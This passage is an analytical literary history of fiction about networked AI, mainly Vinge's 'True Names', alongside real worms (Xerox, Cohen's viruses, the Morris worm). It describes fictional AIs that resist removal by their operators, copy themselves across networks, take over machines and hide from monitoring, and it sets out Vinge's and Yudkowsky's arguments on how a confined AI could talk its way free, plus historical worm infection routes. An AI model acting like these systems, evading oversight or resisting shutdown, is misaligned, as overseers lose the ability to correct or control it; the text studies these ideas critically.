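Vinge gives no date for the story, but its ARPANET is more than half a century old, which places it around 2020. Nearly every job involves a "data set", a screen and keypad connected to a worldwide network. The real ARPANET connected about two hundred computers when the novella came out. In the story, the American government has spent thirty years handing much of its work to programs, which allocate resources, suggest legislation and outline military strategy.

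Skilled users enter the network through a Portal, a device with five electrodes that stick to the scalp. It carries about 50,000 bits a second, roughly as much as a single long-distance ARPANET line and far too little for television. Vinge explains that the Portal sends only cues and that the user's imagination supplies the rest, much as a reader can picture a whole scene from a few dozen words. The result is the Other Plane, a landscape of swamps, castles and monsters in which every object stands for something in a computer. A row of stepping stones is a route from one network to the next, and a spell is a program. A user who "dies" there suddenly loses the connection and any work that isn't backed up.

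The best of these users call themselves warlocks. They steal from criminals, tamper with tax records and play tricks on officials, mostly for fun. They hide their legal names even from one another, because anyone who learns a warlock's True Name can blackmail him or turn him in. Roger Pollack, who writes interactive novels in northern California, belongs to the most famous group, the Coven, under the name Mr. Slippery. Government agents work out who he is and tell him to find the Mailman or lose his licence to use a computer.

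### The Mailman's delays

The Mailman is a member of the Coven but never appears in person. Members communicate with it through a teleprinter in a corner of the castle, an electric typewriter that prints messages sent from a distance. They type a message, and an hour or a week later it prints an answer of up to several thousand words. For a long time they find this too dull to pursue and assume the Mailman is some clown with cheap equipment. Then it begins recruiting. It promises its followers real political power and offers as proof a recent coup in Venezuela, where a warlock called DON.MAC is supposedly running the country.

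Investigators discovered the intrusion because a few departments of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper, and those records did not match decisions that computers had issued in the commission's name. The investigators then compared old printouts of the government's decision programs with the versions in use. Only the older departments had such printouts, and about thirty per cent of the programs there showed tampering. Sheldon's complaint about P-1 was that armies of administrators would surely cross-check something. Vinge's administrators do, though largely by luck, and they succeed because an intruder on the network cannot alter paper records.

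Erythrina, one of the Coven's most powerful members, is the first to treat the Mailman's delay in responding as evidence. The Mailman does many things faster than she can, so she concludes that ordinary programs do the quick work, while whatever directs them needs at least an hour to respond. Pollack considers whether people in space could be responsible, but only about six hundred live off the Earth, and none of their settlements is much more than a light-second away. Erythrina suspects that aliens in the asteroid belt are taking over the world's computers because this takes far fewer resources than an invasion. A one-hour round trip for messages would put the Mailman half a light-hour away, about 3.6 times as far as the Sun, which fits the far side of the belt.

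The distance from the Earth to any asteroid changes over the year, however, so the delay should change too. Erythrina supposes that the Mailman adds extra waiting time to hide the pattern. With that assumption, her theory can explain any delay of more than an hour, so the only way to test it is to look for the transmissions.

### Copy after copy

The government gives the pair access to its computers through an old ARPANET entrance in Laurel, Maryland. Within minutes they have searched five years of signals from space and found nothing. To search further, they take more computing power, first from other users in North America, then from Europe and Asia, and finally from the armed forces. Their minds grow as much of their thinking moves onto these machines. They discover that a single hidden interest controls all of Venezuela, large parts of Alaska and most of the economic base of the low-orbit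 satellite network.

Their opponent turns out to be DON.MAC, vastly enlarged. Erythrina notices that its tactics lack imagination and decides that no person is behind it. She believes the Mailman killed the real DON.MAC and modelled its automatic defences on him. The simulator fights by seizing processors and communication lines. It also aims a laser satellite at Pollack's house and blacks out the part of Providence, Rhode Island, where Erythrina lives. To reconnect, she has to tell Pollack her name and address so that he can point a military antenna at her roof.

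To remove DON.MAC, Pollack and Erythrina first cut its connections. They shut it out of the satellites until it has only land lines and, finally, a single military network between Washington and Denver. Then they find its code and erase the running copy. The Mailman has planted many other copies, and a new one starts after each erasure, but each has fewer processors, and eventually no more appear. Pollack and Erythrina then use the inactive copies to trace the simulator's changes to other programs and undo them.

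Deep in the military network they also find hundreds of trillions of bytes of code, more than 30,000 times the storage P-1 ever had. It seems connected to DON.MAC, but even using most of the world's computers, they cannot tell what it does. They overwrite it with random data. Erythrina realises only later that this code was the Mailman itself. If they had erased only what they recognised, they would have destroyed its defences and left it alive.

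The three combatants take over almost every connected processor in the world as they fight. Telephone and video service stops, nearly a billion people stare at blank screens, and thousands of aircraft circle over airports that cannot land them all before some run out of fuel. A depression follows. Ten weeks later the American welfare system is still not working properly, and Pollack doubts that the government would have survived without his and Erythrina's help. Leinster's technicians refused to turn off the tank because they feared this kind of collapse, and the people in *Transcendence* (2014) accept a longer one. Removing the Mailman did far more visible damage than the Mailman itself, which had run for years without any such effect.

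Vinge is less convincing about what the public would believe. DON.MAC sets off three nuclear warheads in their Utah silos to make a point, and more missiles explode across the middle of the country as it loses. Yet ten weeks later the government is still blaming programming errors and vandals, and nobody mentions the explosions.

### What the NSA left behind

Pollack and Erythrina consider keeping their powers. She calculates that they would have to destroy four to six large cities to secure their rule and would then need a secret police, so they give the computers back. Months later another warlock tells Pollack that something like the Mailman is still on the network and that its style resembles Erythrina's. Pollack takes a pistol to Providence, where he finds that Erythrina is Debby Charteris, a frail old woman who started work when computers still read punched cards and later helped design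 the control programs for missile defence. She has worked out who the Mailman was.

About ten years earlier, she explains, an NSA team tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a kernel, a small seed program designed to live inside a large system and gradually grow in power and awareness, independently of the operators' policies and mistakes. The project was expensive because the program ran slowly and used vast amounts of storage. The managers also saw the resemblance to Frankenstein, or at least a threat to their own positions, and stopped the project.

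Erythrina thinks a copy of the kernel stayed in the system. Researchers are careless about anything outside their immediate interest, and her own missile-defence project once lost thousands of megabytes "between the cracks" of its databases. A forgotten file would normally just sit there, but the team had designed the kernel to look after itself if it started running. It grew partly because that was its purpose and partly because the networks around it kept getting bigger.

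The program's makers relied entirely on cancelling the project to get rid of it, and apparently nobody checked that every copy had gone. Because nobody had imprisoned the program, it did not have to break a supervisor, as P-1 did, or trick a guard, and nothing suggests that it ever thought of itself as escaping. In a clumsier organisation, the leftover kernel might have used enough storage to be noticed at once, but it started small and grew no faster than the machines it ran on.

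According to Erythrina, the Mailman too was following its instructions. Its designers had asked it to protect the system from everyone, which came to include the owners. The designers had good reason to make it independent of the operators, because operators make mistakes and a defence that any of them could switch off would be weak. That independence also left it with no reason to obey an operator who wanted to remove it. Erythrina suspects that the Mailman would eventually have announced itself and used nuclear blackmail to bring the rest of the world under its protection.

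The agents first told Pollack that the armed forces and the NSA were safe because they had their own systems, and that the Mailman had given itself away by trying to get into the NSA. Yet the unreadable code was deep inside the military network. One agent later suggests that the failed attempts were meant to mislead the government into thinking its most secret computers were clean. That would be a clever plan, but it is odd that a program so anxious to stay hidden would draw attention to itself, and Vinge leaves this unresolved.

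### Buying seconds with hours

The Mailman was slow because it was short of computing power. Erythrina says it needed hours of processing for seconds of self-awareness. Its programs had been running for several years, but she says it had been conscious for only fifteen or twenty hours by the time she and Pollack destroyed it.

If "several years" means three, the Mailman's programs had run for about 26,300 hours. Dividing that by 17.5 hours of awareness, the middle of Erythrina's estimate, gives a ratio of about 1,500 to 1, so each second of awareness took 25 minutes of processing. The ratio would be 1,000 to 1 for two years and 5,000 to 1 for the ten years since the NSA project. These are averages, and the Mailman probably thought faster towards the end, when it had taken over more machines.

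The Mailman could hardly have composed its own letters at such speeds. A person needs twenty minutes to speak 3,000 words at an ordinary pace. At 1,500 to 1, twenty minutes of awareness would take three weeks, and the teleprinter never took that long. Either the Mailman could produce language much faster than people do, or it decided what it wanted to say and let simpler programs write the text. The second possibility fits Vinge's description, since DON.MAC and the other simulators handled everything that had to happen quickly.

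The delay was a good disguise. Pollack and Erythrina both believe that no program can imitate a person for long, because a simulator becomes repetitive and cannot cope with surprises. But they are thinking of live conversation, in which a program has to answer within a second or two, and a correspondent who replies by post has no such limit. Vinge's choice of a teleprinter is probably also a joke, because Alan Turing recommended one for this kind of test in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. The monster that guards the Coven's castle, a simulator that nobody mistakes for a person, wears an Alan Turing T-shirt.

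The delay is also the only clue to what the Mailman is. Erythrina correctly guesses that it is a real limitation rather than a trick, but she mistakenly looks for something far away instead of something slow. Pollack makes a similar mistake about her. When she sometimes freezes for a moment in the Other Plane, he blames a change of satellites. In fact she has had a stroke and her mind wanders. She has written a program that keeps a copy of the last thirty seconds of her short-term memory and reloads it when her attention fails. In serious lapses, the program fills in for her for a few seconds.

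Abbate says the shortage of computing power helps drive the plot, because it slows the Mailman's growth and forces the government to open its machines to the warlocks. The shortage also makes the Mailman more believable than P-1. Byrd, reviewing Ryan's novel in the year *True Names* came out, doubted that even 20,000 computers would make P-1 intelligent. Vinge answered that sort of objection by giving his program a mind that needed a lot of computing power for every second it ran. But he doesn't explain how the kernel learned to use its growing resources, just as Ryan didn't explain how P-1 learned to understand English.

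### Erythrina's copy

While Pollack was giving up his powers, Erythrina stayed behind for a few minutes studying the ruins of the Mailman, and he briefly feared that she meant to rule alone. She found that she could adapt its kernel to take in any personality, and since then she has transferred a little more of herself whenever she enters the Other Plane. She expects that when her body dies, the program will carry on as her. Her memory program had already begun a similar gradual upload.

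Erythrina will be as slow as the Mailman until she can design faster processors. If she ran 1,500 times slower than a human, a ten-minute conversation with her would take more than ten days. If computers doubled in speed every two years, she would catch up with human beings in about 21 years and then overtake them. At the end, Pollack reflects that everyone, himself included, will one day own as much computing power as the whole planet has now.

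Vinge presents this as a happy ending, with some reason. Erythrina has already turned down a chance to rule the world. She tells Pollack the truth when she could have deceived him, and says he could probably still stop her. Pollack decides that every species must pass through a few years when its future depends on the goodwill of one or two individuals, and he thanks God that it was Erythrina and not the Mailman.

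The evidence in the same scene is less comforting. Government agents are listening, but Erythrina has replaced the conversation they hear with tearful small talk. Pollack had already wondered whether the building's teenage security guards worked for her. They have taken his gun, and she assures him that the agents will never hear about it. He decides for the whole human race, in secret, after perhaps half an hour with a friend he is half in love with. Nobody will be able to reverse the decision once she becomes fast enough, and he cannot know whether her mind will keep Debby Charteris's scruples after growing for centuries on other people's computers.

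The Mailman may not be completely gone either. Erythrina is sure that copies of the kernel are still hidden, and she plans to deal with each one as it appears. The main protection against them is a program that also grew from the kernel.

### Minsky and other readers

Marvin Minsky, whom Hogan had consulted for *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, admired *True Names*. Abbate recounts that Minsky made it the subject of a speech at a science-fiction awards banquet soon after it came out. His afterword to the 1984 edition is mostly about how little people know about how their own minds work, but in a few paragraphs he considers what will happen when people stop writing programs step by step and simply tell computers what they want.

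He expects people to be bad at this because they deceive themselves about their own wishes. He adds that the more freedom a servant has to choose its methods, the more likely it is to fulfil a request in a way nobody intended. But he reserves the name "ultimate risk" for goal-seeking programs designed to make themselves more powerful through learning. He argues that people will be tempted to build them, partly to avoid working out what they want. It would then take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for such a program to put its own goals before people's.

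Minsky lists the Mailman as an example of a machine with motives of its own, but it doesn't quite fit, since by Erythrina's account in the novella the NSA gave it its motive. His more general warning fits the Mailman better, because the NSA team asked for protection, let the program decide how to provide it, and gave it the means to become stronger.

He also asks whether Erythrina's enlarged copy would really be Erythrina or only a new being that resembles her. He doesn't answer directly, because she is fictional, and instead considers what makes a real person the same self. He concludes that people are already processes running in a machine they don't understand. This makes the copy seem less strange but doesn't settle whether Erythrina survives.

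Most of the readers Abbate discusses were more interested in the Other Plane than in the Mailman. Daniel Hillis, who designed a supercomputer with thousands of processors working at once, recommended the novella in 1992 to people who wanted to know what virtual worlds might be like. Mark Pesce, who co-created a standard for three-dimensional graphics on the web, wrote that he was among those who had devoted their careers to realising Vinge's vision. The designers of *Habitat*, Lucasfilm's 1985 online game, put Vinge's face on the game's money.

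Tim May, a physicist who had worked at Intel, read the novella in 1986 and adopted its idea of secret names. Two years later he wrote a manifesto predicting that strong encryption would let people deal with each other anonymously and beyond the reach of governments. The Cypherpunks, whose mailing list he helped lead from 1992, encouraged new members to read *True Names*. Leonard Foner, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, thought the book showed how much governments could see if ordinary people lacked such encryption.

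Abbate, writing about three decades after the novella, judged that self-aware programs with their own desires were the only technology in it that seemed nowhere near being achieved. She also thought that people worried more about fraud, identity theft and the safety of children, and that few still feared an attack by such a program, though that fear has since returned.

Its influence on other fiction is harder to establish. *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, by Max More, calls the novella a tremendous influence on writers such as William Gibson, who wrote *Neuromancer* (1984). Gibson had already described his own version of cyberspace in "Burning Chrome", a 1982 story, so he may have reached the idea independently. *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, credits the novella with creating many of the now standard ideas about artificial intelligence and virtual worlds. That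 credit is fairer for virtual worlds than for artificial intelligence, because a program that hides in a network and takes over other people's computers had appeared in Ryan's novel four years earlier.

### A sleeping program in *A Fire Upon the Deep*

Vinge returned to the forgotten program in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), a much longer novel set thousands of years in the future. In the novel, natural law limits how well minds can work in each part of the galaxy. Near the centre, only minimal forms of intelligence are possible. Earth lies in the next region out, the Slow Zone, where people can think but true artificial intelligence cannot exist. Computers work better farther out, and beings far more intelligent than humans live at the edge.

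Human researchers travel to the inner edge of this outermost region to open an old archive and unknowingly wake a superintelligence in it, later called the Blight. It slowly takes over their laboratory. As it develops, each hour becomes longer for it than its entire life before, so it doesn't share the Mailman's problem with speed. When the researchers realize the danger and try to flee, only one of their two ships escapes.

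The Blight then spreads across an interstellar network that Vinge modelled on Usenet, the discussion system that connected many universities and companies at the time. It seizes archives and whole civilisations, and it can control both machines and living people, including every member of one friendly alien species. Searching computers for copies, as Pollack and Erythrina did, would not work against the Blight because it can also live in the people doing the searching.

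A character on the ship that escaped sets off the Countermeasure it is carrying, and the Slow Zone expands by thousands of light years and swallows the Blight, which can no longer think. Pollack and Erythrina had weakened DON.MAC by taking away its processors, whereas the Countermeasure limits what any processor in the region can do. It also ruins thousands of civilisations that depended on such machines, and trillions of people die.

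### The prisoner who thinks faster

Vinge (1993) dealt with imprisonment directly in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence, after which people could no longer foresee or control events. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

In the paper, Vinge cites *True Names* only to set its premise aside. He considers it possible but far-fetched that people could create a mind of human quality on weak hardware by accepting that it would be "literally slow". He argues that writing the software would probably take many failed attempts, so hardware would be much more powerful than a brain by the time the first self-aware machine arrived, and the machine would be fast from the start.

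Vinge was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had suggested that people could keep superhuman machines under physical confinement or strict rules and use their results safely. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, able to exchange only limited data with masters who thought a million times more slowly. He was sure that the prisoners, over several years of their own time, would think of some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

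At that ratio, the prisoner lives through a year in about 32 seconds of the masters' time. If the masters take a three-week holiday, the prisoner has more than 57,000 years to plan. The Mailman was at a similar disadvantage to the masters, since a person had 25 minutes to think for every second it had. An enemy who had understood this could have finished most of a search before the Mailman knew it was being hunted.

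The prisoner needs more than speed to escape, because its masters can take as long as they like to examine its advice, or refuse to act on it. The argument works only if the advice is so useful that they want to follow it and so subtle that they cannot find the trap. That depends on the quality of the prisoner's thinking as well as its speed. Vinge recognised the difference, remarking that a dog's mind running very fast might not arrive at any human insight in a thousand years. Masters who never acted on the machine's answers would be safe, but they would have had little reason to build it.

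He rejected built-in rules because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the dangerous ones. Because of the same competition, he thought laws against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first. The managers in *True Names* did stop their project, and no competitor took it up, but they overlooked a copy of the program.

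In the forum post *satchlj's shortform*, satchlj quotes Vinge's passage on confinement at length, calls him remarkably prescient, and wonders whether anyone has had really new insights into the broad problem since. Vinge stated the difficulty very clearly, but he left out most of what someone trying to confine a machine would want to know, such as whether it would help to allow only short answers or to have a second machine check the first one's advice.

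In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing-list message he wrote at eighteen, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) recalled how page 47 of a library copy of *True Names* changed his world. Two years later he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. The book was probably the 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, and the page seems to belong to Vinge's comments on an earlier story, about a chimpanzee whose intelligence a computer enhances. There Vinge explains why a writer cannot predict what will happen after somebody creates a mind greater than human. If so, Yudkowsky was responding to this idea rather than to the Mailman. His message also quotes Vinge's foreword, in which Vinge admits that he had wanted interstellar empires but could not escape the consequences of his own optimism. Yudkowsky took from it that a good philosophy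 is one that contradicts its owner's wishes.

In 2002 Yudkowsky tested the "helpful advice" argument in typed conversations. He played a confined artificial intelligence, and a volunteer who was confident of refusing to release it played the guard. He persuaded the first two volunteers to let him out, without the advantage of thinking a million times faster than they did. He has kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge whether his arguments would work on a guard who had more at stake than in a game.

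## Real worms and the fiction of the 1980s

Around the time Vinge was writing *True Names*, Shoch and Hupp were letting programs spread from machine to machine at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. In November 1988, a student's program spread across the internet without permission. None of these programs could learn or understand anything, but they all copied themselves to new machines and kept running when people switched off the old ones, as P-1 and the Mailman do.

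### The Xerox worm

The centre had more than a hundred Altos, early personal computers connected by Ethernet, a fast network for a single building. At night many of them were idle except for running memory tests. The two researchers thought of them as one computer with a hundred processors. They wanted to run a large calculation on the idle machines overnight and remove it in the morning, when people came back to work. A colleague called programs that used the machines this way vampires.

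A worm consisted of segments, one to a machine, and each segment stored the worm's intended size. To find another machine, a segment tried the network's addresses in ascending order, sending each computer a short message to check whether it was free. A machine running the memory test replied that it was free. The segment then sent that machine a request to restart and load a program over the network. Altos did this routinely, but in this case the segment supplied the program. No message could force an Alto to abandon a program that was already running. The researchers also left out the software for writing to a disk, so that a worm could not damage files on a disk left in the drive.

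The segments reported to one another at intervals. If one went too long without reporting, the others removed it from their lists and assigned one machine to find a replacement, much as Brunner's tapeworm repaired itself. Because each segment wrote to every other, a worm with *n* segments sent *n*(*n* − 1) messages in each round, or 6 messages for three segments and 9,900 for a hundred. Many of the worms had only three or four segments, and a job that needed more machines could use several small worms together.

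The simplest worm did nothing except keep itself running. Another displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. A third was an alarm clock that telephoned people at times they had chosen, and every segment held the full list of calls in case a machine failed. The researchers also used worms to draw animated pictures and to test the network connections of up to 120 Altos.

One night they left a small worm running as a test, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When they restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm took it over within moments and crashed it again. They guessed that a copy of the worm had been damaged in transit between machines and could no longer start properly, so the worm never reached its full size and kept looking for new segments. Nobody could tell which computers still held working copies, and some of the computers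 that might have held them were in locked rooms.

The researchers had worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop. A separate program sent every worm a command to halt, and they all did, leaving a hundred dead machines around the building. The command worked because the damaged copies still contained the code that responded to it. P-1 could rewrite its own code, so Gregory had no guarantee that his destruct routine would still work.

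Worms could also outgrow their limits without any damage to their code. If a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable and somebody unplugs the device that joins the two halves, each segment treats the other as lost and starts a replacement. When the connection returns, there are four segments instead of two. The researchers added more checks and wrote a "worm watcher" that could shrink or stop any worm that grew too large. After that the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month.

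Besides quoting Brunner, Shoch and Hupp used their acknowledgements to recommend *The Adolescence of P-1* to readers interested in programs that run on many machines. An October 1981 column in the Christian Science Monitor, *The worm that invades computers*, opens with a card advertising Theodore Roszak's forthcoming novel *Bugs*, in which an infestation of the world's computers brings modern society to a halt. The columnist thought the Xerox worm did essentially what Roszak had in mind, and wrongly wrote that it destroyed whatever programs were running on the machines it invaded, when it took only idle ones. The columnist did point out that the worm was unlikely to get loose because it needed Ethernet and one particular kind of computer.

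Brunner's word "tapeworm" had reached film by 1983. Dan C. (2019) recalls in a mailing-list discussion of worms that the military staff in *WarGames* consider sending a tapeworm into their runaway computer but decide it is too risky.

### Cohen's viruses

Fred Cohen thought of his first virus on 3 November 1983, for a weekly seminar on computer security. His teacher Len Adleman suggested the name "virus". Cohen (1984) explains in *Experiments with Computer Viruses* that he spent eight hours writing it on a shared computer running Unix, an operating system common in universities. He hid it in a new program that drew diagrams of a user's files, then announced the program on the system's bulletin board. When users ran the program, the virus spread to their own programs.

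In five trials, the virus always gained complete control of the computer within an hour, and once in under five minutes. Each copy had the permissions of whoever ran it, and sooner or later an administrator ran one, so the virus used no flaw in the system. Cohen later found that administrators tended to try new programs as soon as someone announced them.

In 1984 Cohen repeated the experiment on a Univac mainframe with military-style security. The system kept secret information from people without clearance but let people with clearance run programs written by those without it, so the virus spread from a lower level to a higher one. After the first trials, the administrators of the Unix machine banned all further security experiments. Cohen complained that a ban would deter only the people they could trust anyway.

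Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, also proved that no program can correctly sort all other programs into viruses and non-viruses. If such a detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, spreads if the result is "harmless" and does nothing if the result is "virus", so either result would be wrong. The proof resembles Turing's 1936 argument about programs that may never stop.

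Cohen's result rules out a perfect detector, but one that misses a few viruses or raises some false alarms can still be useful. A detector can recognise any particular virus, for instance by a distinctive first line, although the virus's author can then change that line. Cohen's remarks on removal matter more for the fiction. If a computer stays in use during the cleaning, programs that are still infected can reinfect the clean ones, and the work may never end. Either the cleaning has to be faster than the virus, or people have to stop using at least part of the system for a while.

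### The Morris worm

The internet grew out of the ARPANET during the 1980s, as universities and government agencies joined their own networks to it. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, puts the number of main computers on the internet at about 200 in 1982, 20,000 in early 1987 and more than 60,000 in early 1989. Nobody was in charge of the whole network, and each site looked after its own security.

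Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell University. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor the network's security was by releasing a worm that would spread widely without being noticed. He may have known that a worm had accidentally brought down the internal network of the computer maker DEC in 1980. Dan C. quotes Paul Winalski, the engineer responsible, as saying that a colleague told Morris about it when Morris was a summer intern at DEC.

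Morris released his worm at about five in the afternoon on 2 November 1988, from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) so that nobody would trace it to Cornell. It had four ways into a machine:

- Sendmail, the program that delivered electronic mail, had a test mode in which a message could be addressed to a command instead of a person. The computer then carried out the command. Many machines arrived from the manufacturer with this mode switched on.
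- Finger, a program for looking up a computer's users, set aside 512 bytes for each request but did not check the length. The worm sent 536 bytes. The excess overwrote the record of where the program should go next, and the machine began to run instructions hidden in the request.
- Many computers kept lists of other machines whose users could log in without a password.
- The worm guessed passwords, trying each user's name forwards and backwards, then 432 likely words, then the computer's own spelling dictionary. At some sites this found more than half of the passwords, as Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, reports. People often used the same password on several machines.

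Whichever way it got in, the worm first sent a 99-line program, which the victim's computer translated into machine instructions. This program then fetched the rest of the worm. The worm carried two ready-made versions of itself, one for Sun 3 workstations and one for DEC's VAX computers, and tried them in turn. It failed on any other kind of computer.

Morris wanted only one copy on each machine, because many copies would slow the machine and reveal the worm. Each new copy was supposed to check whether another was already running, and if so, one of the two would quit. An administrator could have defeated the worm with a program that imitated an existing copy, so Morris let one copy in seven run regardless.

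Accounts differ on how that exception worked. The Second Circuit says the worm copied itself anyway on every seventh "yes". Spafford, who studied the code, found that one copy in seven never checked for others. Eichin and Rochlis, who took the worm apart at MIT, report the same in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989), and the code is better evidence than a judge's summary. In practice the two rules have much the same result. One computer in the University of Chicago physics department recorded more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m. If every attempt had succeeded, about 32 of the new copies would never have checked for others.

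The check was also badly written. A copy that was set to quit still collected addresses and guessed passwords before it did. If several copies arrived within a few seconds, most of them stopped checking and kept running. On a slow machine, a copy might also time out before it got an answer and run as if it were the only one. The more overloaded a computer became, the more likely it was to accumulate copies. At the University of Utah, the queue of programs waiting to run reached about 100 within an hour or so of the first infection. Fewer than ten was normal for such a machine at night.

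Morris expected people to shut down their computers every week or two, which would have cleared out the extra copies. But he underestimated how often the worm would reach the same computer again, and the copies piled up within hours.

### Counting the victims

In most histories, the worm infected 6,000 computers. The figure dates from the evening of 3 November, when MIT staff told a visiting Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected a tenth of MIT's 2,000. Reporters applied the same fraction to the whole internet. Eichin and Rochlis, who were there, call the ten per cent "a pure guess", though it seemed reasonable at the time. Seven months later GAO was still repeating the figure of 6,000, qualified by "reportedly".

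Spafford put the share of infected machines at under five per cent, or fewer than 3,000, without explaining how he knew. Reports from single sites don't settle the matter. At SRI, a research institute in California, between a third and a half of the 120 machines in one centre had the worm, while the University of Pennsylvania recorded 210 attempts and no infections. Somebody at Stanford reported that it had reached most of the university's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If that was accurate, Stanford alone accounted for nearly half of Spafford's maximum. Nobody made a full count, and the evidence supports nothing more precise than "a few thousand".

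### The clean-up

Restarting an infected computer cleared it for only a few minutes, until a neighbouring computer infected it again. Staff at MIT's statistics centre tried for hours to get rid of the worm and could not understand why it kept coming back. Cohen had described this kind of endless reinfection, and the worm caused it across a whole network.

Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, posted a repair for Sendmail just before six in the morning on 3 November. They also suggested renaming the program that translated the worm's 99 lines into machine instructions, so that the worm could not find it. That afternoon Purdue University found the worm back on computers that already had the Sendmail repair. Purdue's staff warned other sites that the worm also used the lists of trusted machines, but hardly anybody yet understood the flaw in Finger. In the evening Purdue confirmed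 that administrators could use a simpler defence. The worm always tried to write itself to a file named "sh" in a certain folder, and it could not create the file if a folder named "sh" was already there.

Many sites had cut themselves off from the network or turned off their mail. Disconnecting completely kept out both the worm and the instructions for removing it. Turning off only the mail was worse, because the worm had other ways in. A friend of Morris's at Harvard posted an anonymous warning at 3.34 on the first morning, with three correct steps for stopping the worm. The warning reached MIT's main mail computer about fifty hours later.

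By Friday morning teams at MIT and Berkeley had worked out the whole program from its machine code. Most sites were back on the network by the following Tuesday, though monitors still recorded attempted infections in early December, apparently from forgotten copies. The worm had destroyed no data, but dealing with it cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. The court gave Morris three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

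Spafford noticed that Morris's worm contained nothing that could halt it. The Xerox researchers could stop all their worms with one message, and Morris could have built in something similar. But he wanted his worm to be hard to kill, and anyone who took the program apart could have used such a command to stop it.

### What the worms needed

Ryan's P-1 had to learn how to break into computers, but Morris's worm tried the same few tricks in the same order on every machine and still reached much of the American research network in one night. It almost never gained the administrator's privileges that Gregory Burgess spent years looking for, and it did not need them, because an ordinary user's account could run a program and open connections to other computers.

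The variety of computers on the network did more to limit the worm than any defense. Eichin and Rochlis point out that most machines were never in danger because the worm could run on only two types, and compare this to genetic diversity in a population of animals. Spafford warns against making systems incompatible on purpose, since the people who stopped the worm depended on sharing programs and repairs. A network of identical machines is easier to infect but also easier to repair. In fiction, variety is a serious obstacle to a program that spreads everywhere, because it needs a working version of itself for each kind of computer.

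The other limit was the worm's growth. People noticed the Xerox worm because it crashed Altos, and Morris's because it slowed computers until users could not read their mail. Ryan had foreseen this problem, since Gregory tells his program to take only what the owners will not miss. Morris wanted the same restraint in 1988, and his failure suggests that it is much harder to achieve than Ryan assumed, even for a program that had little to do except guess passwords. A mind that needs a great deal of computing power would have to take far more from its hosts and still go unnoticed.

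### Hired help in *Neuromancer*

William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) came out four years before the Morris worm. Gibson wrote it on a manual typewriter and had little interest in how programs spread. His artificial intelligence, Wintermute, already has access to machines across the network. It rings each public telephone in a row as the hero walks past, and it operates machinery on a space station from its computer in Berne.

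Wintermute belongs to the Tessier-Ashpools, a rich and decaying family who live on the station. Its builders gave it a drive to merge with a second intelligence, Neuromancer, but also physical limits that prevent the merger. They designed it so that it cannot know the password that would release it. An international police force named after Alan Turing also watches for any artificial intelligence that tries to make itself smarter, and one character says that every AI has "an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead".

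So Wintermute hires people. Case is a hacker whose former employers damaged his nervous system so that he could no longer enter cyberspace, Gibson's equivalent of Vinge's Other Plane. Wintermute, acting through a human agent, pays for the repair and has sacs of poison placed in his arteries to make sure he finishes the job. Case guides a Chinese military virus through the family's defences slowly enough that the defences do not react. Meanwhile, his partner Molly breaks into the villa, where a daughter of the family has to speak the password to a terminal shaped like a jewelled head.

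The password is the best part of the design because the program cannot know it and a person must say it in a particular room, so copying itself to more computers does not help. The limits fail because both the guards and the burglars are human. The Turing police seem to understand this, since they arrest Case instead of attacking Wintermute's hardware, but Wintermute then kills the three officers with remotely controlled machines.

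The merged intelligence tells Case that it is now the matrix, meaning the whole network, and that it has found another of its kind near Alpha Centauri. Gibson doesn't explain how a mind in two computers came to occupy all the others, or whether their owners noticed. In the sequel, *Count Zero* (1986), it has split into several beings, which some hackers worship as voodoo gods. Nobody in either book tries to remove the intelligence from the network, and it is unclear how anyone could.

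### The unseen caller in "Press Enter"

John Varley's "Press Enter" appeared in *Asimov's Science Fiction* in May 1984 and won the Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards for best novella. Victor Apfel, a Korean War veteran who lives alone, keeps getting a recorded phone message telling him to go to the house next door. There he finds his neighbour, Charles Kluge, dead in front of his computers. Kluge has left Victor a large inheritance. The police are willing to call the death suicide. Lisa Foo, a computer expert from Caltech, discovers that Kluge had been breaking into the systems of secret government agencies and follows his trail into them.

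Lisa comes to suspect that something in those networks has become aware, perhaps only because so many computers are now connected. Then she dies too, killed by a microwave oven whose safety lock somebody has disabled. Her death, like the earlier one, looks like suicide, but Victor is convinced that neither was. Varley never shows the mind that may have killed her or gives it a name or voice, and the story does not establish that it exists.

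In "Press Enter", if the mind exists, nobody built or confined it. Like Clarke's telephone exchange, it has no need to escape because it is already the network. The only barrier left is around the individual. At the end Victor, frightened, air-gaps his house by stripping out the wiring, and lives without electricity or a telephone. The critic N. Katherine Hayles reads the novella as a phobia about being connected, in which the link to the network is unbearably intimate. Her reading explains why the story is so frightening better than the computing does.

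Varley's story is thin as an account of computing. Clarke had already supposed that enough connections would produce a mind, and by 1988 the real internet had tens of thousands of computers and no sign of one. Morris's worm overloaded its hosts, which raises the question of how a mind living on a network would avoid doing the same. That objection can't be made to Varley's story, because nobody knows what its mind is doing on the host computers.

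### A program tells its own story in *ME*

Thomas T. Thomas published *ME: A Novel of Self-Discovery* in 1991, by which time readers had heard of real worms. The narrator is a program called ME, short for Multiple Entity. Pinocchio Inc., a San Francisco firm, has built it to enter other people's computers, steal data and leave undetected. This work requires more independence than earlier programs had, and the firm has also made ME sceptical of what it is told.

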